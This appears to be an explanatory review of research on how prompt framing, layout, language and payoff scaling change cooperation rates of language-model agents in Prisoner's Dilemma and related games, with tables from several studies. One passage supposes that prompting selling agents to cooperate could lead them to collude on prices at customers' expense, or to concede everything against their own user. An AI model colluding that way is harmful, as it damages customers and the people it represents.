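# Prompting AI Agents to Cooperate: Effects, Reliability across Models and Versions, and Comparison with Training

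## How cooperation between AI agents is prompted and measured

AI agents built on language models can negotiate, trade or share work with each other, and often each can gain by exploiting the other. Whether an agent cooperates depends partly on its prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and sometimes on small details of that text. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or exploit the other. The copies cooperated in 98.2% of their choices when a short description of the player's aims was written as prose, but in only 23.0% when nearly the same description was written as a bullet list.

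In game theory, a social dilemma is a situation where each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Most of what researchers know about prompting and cooperation comes from small games of this kind with fixed payoffs, where an experimenter can change one sentence and measure the effect. These games are far from real use. A purchasing agent, for example, gets no table of payoffs and has to judge what the other side stands to gain. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also notes that these studies have mostly used bare models that read a script and have no tools.

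### Prompts and weights

Training determines a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers it uses to compute output from input. A prompt changes the input but not the weights, so its direct influence ends once its text is removed from the input. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, changes the weights. That change carries over into every later conversation, though a prompt can still push the model's behavior in the opposite direction.

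Different people control prompting and training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes three parties. Anthropic, the developer, trains the model. Operators, the companies and individuals who build products on it, usually write the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Users write in the conversation itself. According to the constitution, the model should trust them in roughly that order. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, although its "developers" are what Anthropic calls operators. Operators can sometimes fine-tune a model as well, if the developer sells that as a service or has published the weights, but ordinary users of a chat product can only write prompts.

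In a negotiation, the other agent's messages also become part of the prompt. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions in such material as information, not as orders it must obey. But information can still change an agent's choice. For example, reading "I will match whatever you do" gives an agent a new reason to cooperate, even if it takes no orders from the sender.

Code assembles much of the prompt while the agent runs, rather than a person writing it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds each prompt, processes the answer and calls outside tools. In a repeated game, the harness provides the model's memory by adding a record of the earlier rounds to the prompt before each new one. Whoever wrote that code decided whether the record appears as a table or as sentences, quite possibly without thinking of it as a decision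 about cooperation.

### The games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the best-known social dilemma in 1950, at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker gave it the name Prisoner's Dilemma and a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to betray each other. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Ye and colleagues used, the points are these, with player A's first:

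| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection *dominates*. B faces the same payoffs, so if both follow their own interest, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out, so it doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

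Repeating the game changes the calculation because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, while one who always defects earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). The highest possible total is 32, which a player earns by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer respond.

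If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't lead to cooperation in the last, so both should defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It assumes each player is certain that the other will reason the same way, and people do not behave as it prescribes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

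The backward argument cannot start without a known last round. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $p$, and the other player cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation earns $3/(1-p)$ points on average, while defecting from the start earns $5 + p/(1-p)$. With these payoffs, cooperation earns at least as much when $p$ is one half or higher.

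The prompt in the GPT-5.2 experiment stated that there would be ten rounds. In strict theory, the model should therefore defect throughout, but experience with people suggests a good deal of cooperation. Neither 98.2% nor 23.0% is the right answer, but it is worrying that a change of layout caused the difference.

Experiments that use the Prisoner's Dilemma often include two related games. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst outcome, so one who doubts that the other will cooperate does better to take the safe option. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. In both games the best move depends on what the other player is about to do, so a prompt can change an agent's choice by changing its expectations, without making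 it any more or less selfish. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a purely self-interested agent does best to defect whatever it expects the other player to do.

The public goods game replaces the yes-or-no choice with an amount. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave two models 10 points each at the start of every round, for twenty rounds. Each model put some of its points, from 0 to 10, into a common pot and kept the rest. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. With $C$ for a player's own contribution and $T$ for the total, the player's points for the round are

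$$(10 - C) + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}$$

If A contributes 8 points and B contributes 2, the pot of 10 grows to 16 and each player receives 8. A kept 2 points and ends with 10, while B kept 8 and ends with 16. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. A player who cares only about its own score therefore contributes nothing, whatever the other does. If both players reason this way, each ends with 10 instead of the 16 they would each have if both contributed everything.

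In all of these games, "cooperation" means acting for the joint benefit of the players, which may not benefit people outside the game. Tucker's two prisoners cooperate by keeping silent about a robbery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists price setting by two rival firms among the situations that people model as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and there the firms cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. A prompt that makes two selling agents more cooperative may well lead them to collude. Cooperation can also harm the person an agent works for. An agent that conceded every point in a negotiation would look very cooperative but would not help its user. Askell and colleagues want Claude, when it negotiates for someone, to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

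### Measuring what a prompt does

The usual measure of cooperation is the cooperation rate, the share of choices in which an agent takes the cooperative action. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and treated each run as one observation in their statistics. This is sensible because choices within a run affect one another. One early defection can set off others, so ten defections in one game are much weaker evidence than one defection in each of ten games.

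The measured cooperation rate also depends on how the experimenter treats unreadable replies. In the same study, the software recorded a defection if it still could not read a reply as a move after one retry. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes a similar rule with two retries, and notes that it can only lower the measured rate. This makes the rule conservative for a study that reports high cooperation, but it can bias a comparison of two prompts. If one prompt layout produces more unreadable replies than the other, the model will look less cooperative under that layout even if its readable choices are the same.

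To find the effect of a change in wording, an experimenter compares prompts that describe the same game. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define a payoff-equivalent prompt as one that presents the same actions and the same payoffs, up to a known relabelling. A story about two shops, each of which can hold its price or undercut the other, is payoff-equivalent to the table above if every pair of choices leads to the same pair of scores. For example, each shop must score 3 when both hold, and a shop that undercuts while the other holds must score 5.

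An instruction such as "be selfish" can give an agent a new aim without changing the payoffs, so an agent that defects more after reading it is following the instruction. If an agent's choices change sharply between two prompts with the same payoffs and the same aim, no one has asked for that change. Operators can make use of an instruction's effect, but the effect of formatting, such as a bullet list, is mostly a hazard because few operators would think to look for it.

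The simplest way to report an effect is to subtract one cooperation rate from the other. The result is in percentage points and shows the direction. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues add a robustness score, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}{\log 2}$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are by taking the mean of how far each one is from their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical and $\log 2$ when they do not overlap. $R$ is therefore 1 for an agent whose distribution of choices is the same under both prompts, and 0 for one that always cooperates under one prompt and always defects under the other. With more than two prompts, $R$ is calculated from the pair whose distributions are furthest apart.

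An invented case shows how the score behaves. An agent cooperates 20% of the time under one prompt and 80% under another. The average of the two is an even split, and each prompt's distribution lies equally far from it:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = 0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\,\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.193$$

Dividing by $\log 2$, about 0.693, gives 0.278, so $R$ is about 0.72. The agent has gone from usually defecting to usually cooperating, a 60-point change in its cooperation rate, but a score of 0.72 suggests a fairly steady agent. The same 60-point change can also give a different score, since a move from 0% to 60% gives about 0.60. A move from 40% to 60% gives 0.97, which most readers would take for no effect. $R$ is useful for comparing many games and prompts on one scale, but anyone who wants to know what an agent will do needs the two rates as well.

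Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may also score high because it is ignoring the game. A program that always defects without reading the prompt gets a perfect score of 1, as does one that always cooperates, even against an opponent that has defected in every round so far. Changing the payoffs as well as the wording would test whether the agent's choices respond to the game. The benchmark includes that test only as an optional extension, so its scores alone cannot be used to distinguish an agent that plays consistently from one that ignores the game.

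Even a careful comparison of two rates shows only that a prompt works in one model playing one game. Its effect may differ in other models. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the largest gap between persona layouts was 75.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, so neither model's result would have been a good guide to the other's. The effect also may not last. An agent that cooperates for ten rounds may stop after a hundred, or when the other agent argues with it. Its behavior may also change when the developer replaces the model with a newer version, even if the system prompt stays the same.

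## Telling the same game as a different story

The story around a game can change how people play it even when the payoffs stay the same. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, calling it the "Wall Street Game" for half of them and the "Community Game" for the other half. According to study notes on the paper, Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), the players were 48 male Stanford students in one experiment and Israeli air force trainees in another, where the game had Hebrew names with similar associations. In both experiments, players cooperated more under the community name. A reader's summary on the blog grdphil (2012) puts the gap in the first round at 30 to 40 percentage points or more.

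Dormitory advisers and flight instructors who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions were useless. They also expected the game's name to matter much less than it did. Even when the experimenters drew attention to the two names, the advisers and instructors changed their predictions by only about 15 to 20 points. An operator who reads a prompt and judges its wording harmless may well be underestimating its effect in the same way.

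The effect of a name varies, though. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2020) describes an earlier comparison by Engel and Rand in which people cooperated more under a cooperative description than under a competitive one, but played a neutrally described game much like the cooperative one. The competitive wording therefore seems to have caused most of the difference. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), an experiment in which some players moved first and others followed, people contributed more when the game was called Wall Street, the reverse of the usual result.

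### Business partners and friends

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) reports an early version of this experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which are now several generations old. It used five stories: a meeting between two chief executives, a chat between friends, a diplomatic summit, a negotiation over environmental policy, and a talk between colleagues competing for promotion. The system prompt contained the story, and a separate message gave the payoffs of one of four games. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight. In Prisoner's Delight, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Each model played 300 one-round games for every combination of story and game.

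The results appeared as charts, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read approximate cooperation rates from them for two of the stories. Each cell below gives the rate for the business meeting story first, then the rate for the friends story.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| **Chicken** | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
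| **Stag Hunt** | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| **Prisoner's Delight** | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

Changing the story took GPT-4 from never cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperating almost every time. GPT-4 also responded to payoffs. Within the business story, its cooperation rate rose from 0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 82% in Stag Hunt. GPT-3.5 changed less between stories, but that doesn't show good judgment, because it usually defected even in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting only lowers its score.

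Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 played much the same way in every story except the one about friends, though it cooperated somewhat more in the environmental negotiation. The 99-point gap therefore comes from one story with an unusually large effect, and two stories picked at random would probably have produced a much smaller gap.

That story also changed what the numbers in the payoff table measured and what the model was told about the other player, although the numbers themselves were identical. In the business version, the chief executive's goal was the largest profit for the firm, and the other executive wanted the same for theirs. In the version about friends, the goal was to choose what would be "most beneficial for your friendship" and fit the player's own values, and the points were a subjective score of that. The prompt added that the friend also wanted to preserve the friendship.

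Some of GPT-4's cooperation therefore came from following a new goal. The new goal doesn't explain all of it, because the payoff message still asked for the highest possible score, and the table still gave 10 points for defecting against a cooperator and only 5 for cooperating. A model that went only by the table would have defected among friends too. But the experiment cannot separate how much of the gap came from mentioning friendship and how much came from changing the goal.

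### One vote in two wordings

A much larger and more recent test keeps the goal the same. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote between options A and B, described in two texts. In the first text, every living human has to vote. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half choose B. In the second text, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Both texts ask which option the model would choose if it were a living person, and ask for a one-letter answer.

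Each model answered each text 20 times, each time in a fresh session with no system prompt, giving 1,640 replies per text. The models chose B in 70 replies to the first text (4.3%) and 1,128 replies to the second (68.8%).

Wang and Zhang counted refusals and other unusable replies in these totals. The last column below gives the change among only the replies that picked an option.

| Family (models) | First text: chose B | Second text: chose B | Change in points | Change among usable replies |
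|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3) | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85% | 85 | 85 |
| Doubao (4) | 0% | 84% | 84 | 84 |
| Kimi (3) | 0% | 80% | 80 | 98 |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71% | 71 | 100 |
| Qwen (15) | 5% | 71% | 66 | 66 |
| Grok (3) | 3% | 68% | 65 | 65 |
| GPT (18) | 9% | 71% | 62 | 69 |
| GLM (8) | 4% | 46% | 42 | 54 |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 38% | 38 | 43 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25% | 35% | 10 | 10 |

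The effect looks smaller when refusals are counted. Claude models gave no usable answer in 70 of 280 replies to the first text and 80 of 280 to the second. Otherwise they always chose A after the first text and B after the second, so their reversal was as complete as Mistral's. Across all model families, B's share of usable replies rose from 4.5% to 76.5%.

The difference between Mistral and DeepSeek is based on three models from each family. The statistical tests count every reply as a separate observation, but the 20 replies from each model were probably nearly identical, because the experimenters set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.1. For a claim about families, the number of models is a better measure of the evidence, and three per family is very few.

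Wang and Zhang present a table of outcomes to show that the two texts are equivalent, but the second text omits what happens if exactly half of the people choose B. In the first text, those who chose B survive a tie. The texts are therefore not strictly equivalent, although an exact tie among billions of voters is so unlikely that this difference can hardly explain a 64.5-point change.

The more important difference is which facts each text states outright. The first states that choosing A guarantees survival, but its readers have to work out that everyone will survive if most people choose B. The second states what happens if most people choose B and leaves readers to work out that A guarantees survival. A perfect reasoner would reach the same conclusions from both, apart from the tie, but someone reading quickly would think about their own safety after the first and everyone's after the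 second.

A deeper problem with calling B the cooperative option is that everyone survives if everyone chooses A. Nobody has to take a risk for the group, so this is not a social dilemma in the usual sense. Choosing B helps only people who would choose B anyway, perhaps out of goodwill or by mistake. The choice may be generous, or the model may have overlooked the safe option. The study is strong evidence that wording can reverse a model's answer, but much weaker evidence about willingness to cooperate.

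An appendix to the study provides some evidence that models often overlooked the safe option. With the second text, models chose B in 81% of replies without visible reasoning but in 25% of replies with it. Reasoning gives a model the chance to notice that A is always safe. But this was not a controlled comparison, because the 1,278 replies without reasoning and the 362 with it may have come largely from different models.

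Wang and Zhang also suggest that framing has more effect on agents that cannot communicate, but they did not test this because none of their conditions allowed communication. They tried only one wording of each framing. Swapping a few phrases between the texts would show whether the reversal is caused by "everyone will survive", the missing guarantee for A, or something else.

### Changing the labels, the payoffs or the whole story

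Smaller changes of wording have sometimes had little effect. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) had models play 16 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both with the usual move names and with names from Stag Hunt. "Cooperate" became "stag" and "defect" became "hare", but the payoffs did not change. The stronger models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, played much the same with either set of names. Mistral Large became less consistent with the new names and took longer to adapt to its opponent.

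They also did the reverse, keeping the usual names but changing the payoffs to those of Stag Hunt. Many models then cooperated more, as they should if they are responding to the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 stayed more cautious and often missed the higher payoff from mutual cooperation.

The stronger models' steadiness under the new names is limited evidence because most conditions had only five repetitions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama 3.3 also cooperated in every round against copies of themselves under the original names, so friendlier names could not have raised their cooperation. The names of the moves can matter for people, as the title of *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* indicates, but "stag" and "hare" are not moral labels.

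Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, likewise report that their main results held across robustness checks. The models they tested did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and poorly in games that require coordination.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, removed the story almost completely. Five small open models played 100 rounds in which the moves were called blue and yellow, and the prompt did not mention a prisoner or a dilemma. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, and Falcon and Gemma in at least 87% of rounds. The human players used for comparison cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed.

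These models evidently did not need a friendly story to cooperate. But the experiment used only one framing, so it can't show that framing has little effect on them. The prompt also listed blue, the cooperative move, first, and Gao and Raffo do not report swapping the colors. A model that preferred the first option would have made the same choices as one that always cooperated.

One comparison in that study does bear on how models take in a description. People cooperated about 28 points less with changing partners, but most of the models did not make this adjustment. When the prompt announced that the opponent would change between rounds, Gemma's cooperation fell by only 5 points, Qwen's did not fall, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. The announcement was not the only difference, because the models' opponents also lost their memory in this condition.

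*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) varied the story as much as possible. Llama 3.3 wrote 100 short stories for every combination of topic, relationship and setting. The topics ranged from sport to fifth-century politics, the two characters could be allies, enemies or neutral, and the world could be real or imaginary. All the stories were meant to express the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs without stating them as a table. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then each chose what one character should do.

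GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of stories about allies, 61% of those about neutral parties and 44% of those about enemies. Cooperation also varied by topic. Llama cooperated in 26% of stories about sport but 75% of those about global politics in the 21st century. These differences were fairly systematic, as a simple statistical model correctly predicted between 70% and 74% of each language model's choices from just the topic, relationship, setting and order of the options.

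Robinson and Burden gave the models every story twice, with the order of the two options swapped. The swap changed the decision in 15% of cases for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o. This is a useful baseline because the story and incentives stayed the same. Some of the apparent sensitivity to stories in other studies may be a preference for whichever option comes first.

These stories are closer to real use than a payoff table, but they may not all preserve the same game. In one printed example, about the Roman and Persian rulers of the fifth century, both empires get "moderate growth" whether they both build up their armies or both invest in their economies. In another, about two prime ministers and an American election, a leader who endorses a candidate alone suffers for it, but the other leader gains nothing in particular, so neither has much temptation to defect. A model may therefore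 cooperate more in one topic than in another because the stories imply different payoffs.

### Why a story changes the choice

One explanation is that the story changes what players expect each other to do, rather than what they want. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) describes a human experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues that separates the two. Players took part in a "Community Game" or a "Stock Market Game", sometimes choosing at the same time and sometimes one after the other. Players who moved second had already seen the other's choice, so they didn't have to guess it. If the community name made people want to cooperate, it should still have affected these players, but the effect disappeared.

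Other experiments with people support this. Goerg and colleagues found that describing a choice as giving or as taking changed both behavior and expectations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but had no effect in a dictator game, where one person divides the money and the other has no say. In the leadership experiment where the Wall Street name raised contributions, the effect vanished once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about each other. A later version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), again found the lowest contributions under a community name when the players were called first and second movers. It seems that people take a name as a clue to how others will play, and that the clue can raise or lower the cooperation they expect.

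In the Prisoner's Dilemma, expectations about the other player matter only to a player who wants to match the other's cooperation. Many people seem to want this, and *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods* describes this desire as the proposed link between labels and behavior. Greater trust in the other player can therefore fully explain GPT-4's rise from 0% to 99% cooperation in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma only if GPT-4 was also inclined to return cooperation. In Stag Hunt, the rise from 82% to 100% could come from expectations alone.

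Robinson and Burden's finding of higher cooperation with allies fits this explanation, but it also fits a model following a norm of treating allies well. The human experiment suggests testing between the two by having the model move second, after seeing the other player's choice. If a story about friends still raises cooperation, expectations about that choice are not the reason. None of the model studies above ran this test.

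Another possibility is that the model recognizes a famous game and repeats what it has read about it. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain a choice in Stag Hunt, it called the game a classic prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated anyway because both firms would gain. Robinson and Burden had Claude check the reasons that models gave for their choices. Depending on the model, between 16.5% and 70.5% of the explanations mentioned game theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the cooperation rate was only slightly different when they did. The stronger models' choices also changed little when the moves were renamed. Together, these results suggest that recognizing the game is not the main cause, but they aren't conclusive, because a model can recognize a game without mentioning it.

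Training text could still matter indirectly. When Robinson and Burden moved stories about fifth-century allies from real history to an imaginary world, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 98% to 37%. The model may have learned how real alliances behaved, or the story generator may have written a different kind of conflict for imaginary worlds.

A story may also hint at what the person writing the prompt wants. In the story about friends, the prompt stated the goal outright, and GPT-4 cited that goal when it explained its choice. The voting texts state no goal, so a model may take "everyone will survive" as the outcome the questioner hopes for. But the share choosing B was lower among replies with visible reasoning, which fits better with a quick reaction to prominent words. A model that had worked out what the questioner wanted would have no obvious reason to abandon it after more thought.

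Some of the changes, especially in older models, may have been mistakes. In the published version of their study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), Lorè and Heydari suggest that errors in logic and arithmetic contributed to the changes, along with training data and reasoning specific to each story. GPT-3.5 once justified defecting in Prisoner's Delight by claiming that 2 points was more than 3.

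For GPT-4 and the two friends, the most likely causes of the gap are the stated goal and the information about the other player, but the experiment changed both together. An experimenter could separate them by giving the model the same explicit goal in every version, such as earning the most points for itself, and changing only the story. If the gap then closed, an operator could remove much of a story's influence by adding one sentence to the prompt stating the goal.

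## Changing the layout while keeping the content

An agent given the same goal can make different choices depending on how the prompt is laid out. In the GPT-5.2 experiment by Ye and colleagues, cooperation fell from 98.2% with a paragraph to 23.0% with a bullet list, although both included the instruction to maximize long-term payoff.

### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues changed the layout of a persona prompt, which tells a model what character or aims to adopt. They wrote it as a paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table. In each run, two copies of one model played each other with the same layout. They ran each layout 30 times with each of four models. The figures below are changes in the cooperation rate in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

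| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph → list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Paragraph → table | −1.2* | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| List → table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3* | −6.3* |

All four models cooperated most with the paragraph, but layout otherwise affected them differently. Switching from the list to the table restored nearly all of GPT-5.2's cooperation and most of Claude Haiku 4.5's but made no difference to Gemini's, so tables would be fine for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini. DeepSeek's largest layout effect was a tenth of Claude's.

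The list also made GPT-5.2 worse at the goal it had been given. Its average score fell by 1.48 points a round, about half of the 3 points each player gets when both cooperate. The extra defections therefore probably didn't come from following the instruction about long-term payoff more closely.

The two texts differ in wording as well as layout. The paragraph begins "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff", while the list has a heading and four short commands. The paragraph mentions competitiveness only in its closing words, "while staying competitive", but the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate command, equal in rank to the one about payoff. A model could easily read that command as an instruction to beat the other player. Defecting suits that aim, since a player who defects in every round can never finish behind.

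The list and the table match more closely, since the table repeats the list's four commands word for word and adds a label to each, such as "Goal" for the payoff and "Style" for staying competitive. But the labels also add content, because they mark one line as the aim and another as only a manner of playing. The experiment shows that a new layout plus a few words can reverse a model's behavior, but not that bullet points alone would do so. Putting the paragraph's exact sentences behind bullet points would test that.

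This distinction hardly matters to an operator. Someone who tidies a system prompt into a list makes this kind of edit, trimming words and splitting clauses into separate items, and does not expect it to change how the agent treats others.

Unreadable replies, which the software counted as defections, are another possible cause. Ye and colleagues do not report how many each layout produced. However, every prompt asked for the answer in the same format, so unreadable replies are unlikely to explain a 75-point gap.

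### The game description and the record of past rounds

Ye and colleagues also kept the paragraph persona and changed other parts of the prompt. They described the game in standard terms, in moral terms (cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person) and in terms of risk. The largest difference in cooperation between any two descriptions was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, which cooperated most under the moral description. It was 9.0 points for Gemini (not statistically significant), 8.8 for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Claude. The risk description misstates the game by presenting cooperation as the safer choice. Defecting is safer, because its worst payoff is 1, while the worst payoff for cooperating is 0.

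The moral description raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate under the standard description was at most 80.7%. The same model with the same persona reached 98.2% in the layout experiment, at least 17.5 points higher. Neither experiment was designed to measure this gap, but it is nearly as large as the effect of the moral description. The wording of the task may explain it, since the basic prompt asks for a "reasonable action" given the history and the repeated game, while the standard description sets the goal of maximizing total points.

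The format of the game record had smaller effects. The agents saw past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. Without the statistics, GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 points less with sentences than with a table. No other model showed a statistically significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the format had no effect on them. Gemini's largest gap was 13.8 points, but 30 runs were too few to tell whether it was real. The experiment changed only one part of the prompt at a time, so the record's format might have a larger effect on an agent with the bullet-list persona.

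### How interaction enlarges a small difference

A layout that makes each agent only slightly more likely to defect can still cause a large drop in cooperation between two agents. Both agents read the record of earlier rounds before they move, so when one defects unprovoked, the other sees it and retaliates. The record then gives each agent a reason to keep defecting. Because both agents have the same layout, either can defect first.

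Suppose an agent defects for the rest of the game once its opponent has defected. Until then, it defects in 1% of rounds under one layout and 10% under another. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates in 99% and 90% of rounds, a gap of 9 points. When two such agents play each other for ten rounds under the same layout, their average cooperation rates are about 91% and 45%, a gap of 46 points.

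To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed programs: tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. They then calculated

$$A = S_{\mathrm{LLM}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o}|\Delta_o|$$

$S_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the size of the layout effect when a model plays a copy of itself, and $\Delta_o$ is the effect against program $o$. A positive $A$ means the effect is larger against a copy than the average effect against the programs. For GPT-5.2, changing the layout from paragraph to list gives $A$ = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481, or 48.1 percentage points. Each cell below gives the average effect against the programs, then the effect against a copy, then $A$.

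| | Paragraph → list | Paragraph → table |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.271, 0.752, **+0.481** | 0.589, 0.012, **−0.578** |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.315, 0.777, **+0.462** | 0.429, 0.143, **−0.286** |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.070, 0.357, **+0.287** | 0.074, 0.360, **+0.286** |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 0.101, 0.013, **−0.088** | 0.055, 0.077, **+0.022** |

The list changed DeepSeek's cooperation less between copies than against the programs, the opposite of its effect on GPT-5.2. The table, however, affected GPT-5.2 much less between copies than against the programs, and the gap was even larger than DeepSeek's with the list. An operator who tested the table only between copies would have found a 1.2-point effect and judged it harmless, although it changed cooperation against the programs by an average of 58.9 points.

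Interaction alone can't explain that result. Games against the random program and the one that always defects can account for at most 50 of the 58.9 points, so the layout must also have changed GPT-5.2's choices against a program that cooperates for as long as its opponent does. When copies played each other, they cooperated almost throughout, and the layout had almost no effect.

This is probably because the two prompts described the opponent differently. The prompt for games against a program described an opponent with a fixed, unknown policy, while the prompt for games against a copy of GPT-5.2 described another model with the same prompt framing. $A$ combines the effect of this information with the effect of interaction, so even its positive values may overstate or understate the effect of interaction.

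### The language of the prompt and the size of the numbers

Translating a prompt changes its words but should leave the game the same. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, had older models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. Pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents with a cooperative persona received the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. On a measure of inconsistency across languages, Claude scored 0.79 and GPT-4o scored 0.37. GPT-4o was less consistent than Claude in a one-round game where one player's gain is the other's loss, so consistency across languages in one game did not carry over to the other.

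A fault in the translations weakens this evidence. *Payoff scaling* used prompts from the same software framework, and its appendix discloses that the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the player to maximize its reward. A model that read the penalties as rewards would face a Prisoner's Dilemma with the two moves swapped, and the software would record its selfish choice as cooperation. Proverbio and colleagues probably used the same faulty texts. The French and Vietnamese prompts lack this fault, so Claude's change between English and those languages still counts as evidence, though it is a little less reliable because the study's list of tested models includes Gemini and omits Claude.

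Other comparisons suggest that language affects cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that in a ten-round public goods game with three models, cooperation often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. It suggests that the models interpret early free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese, but cooperation rates alone cannot confirm this explanation. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that letting agents exchange messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic but generally made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages tested.

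The main experiment in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* keeps the content the same more cleanly. It multiplied all the penalties in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which in game theory leaves the game unchanged. Five models played 10,000 games across ten scales and five languages, and every model's cooperation rate changed by more than chance would explain.

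| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

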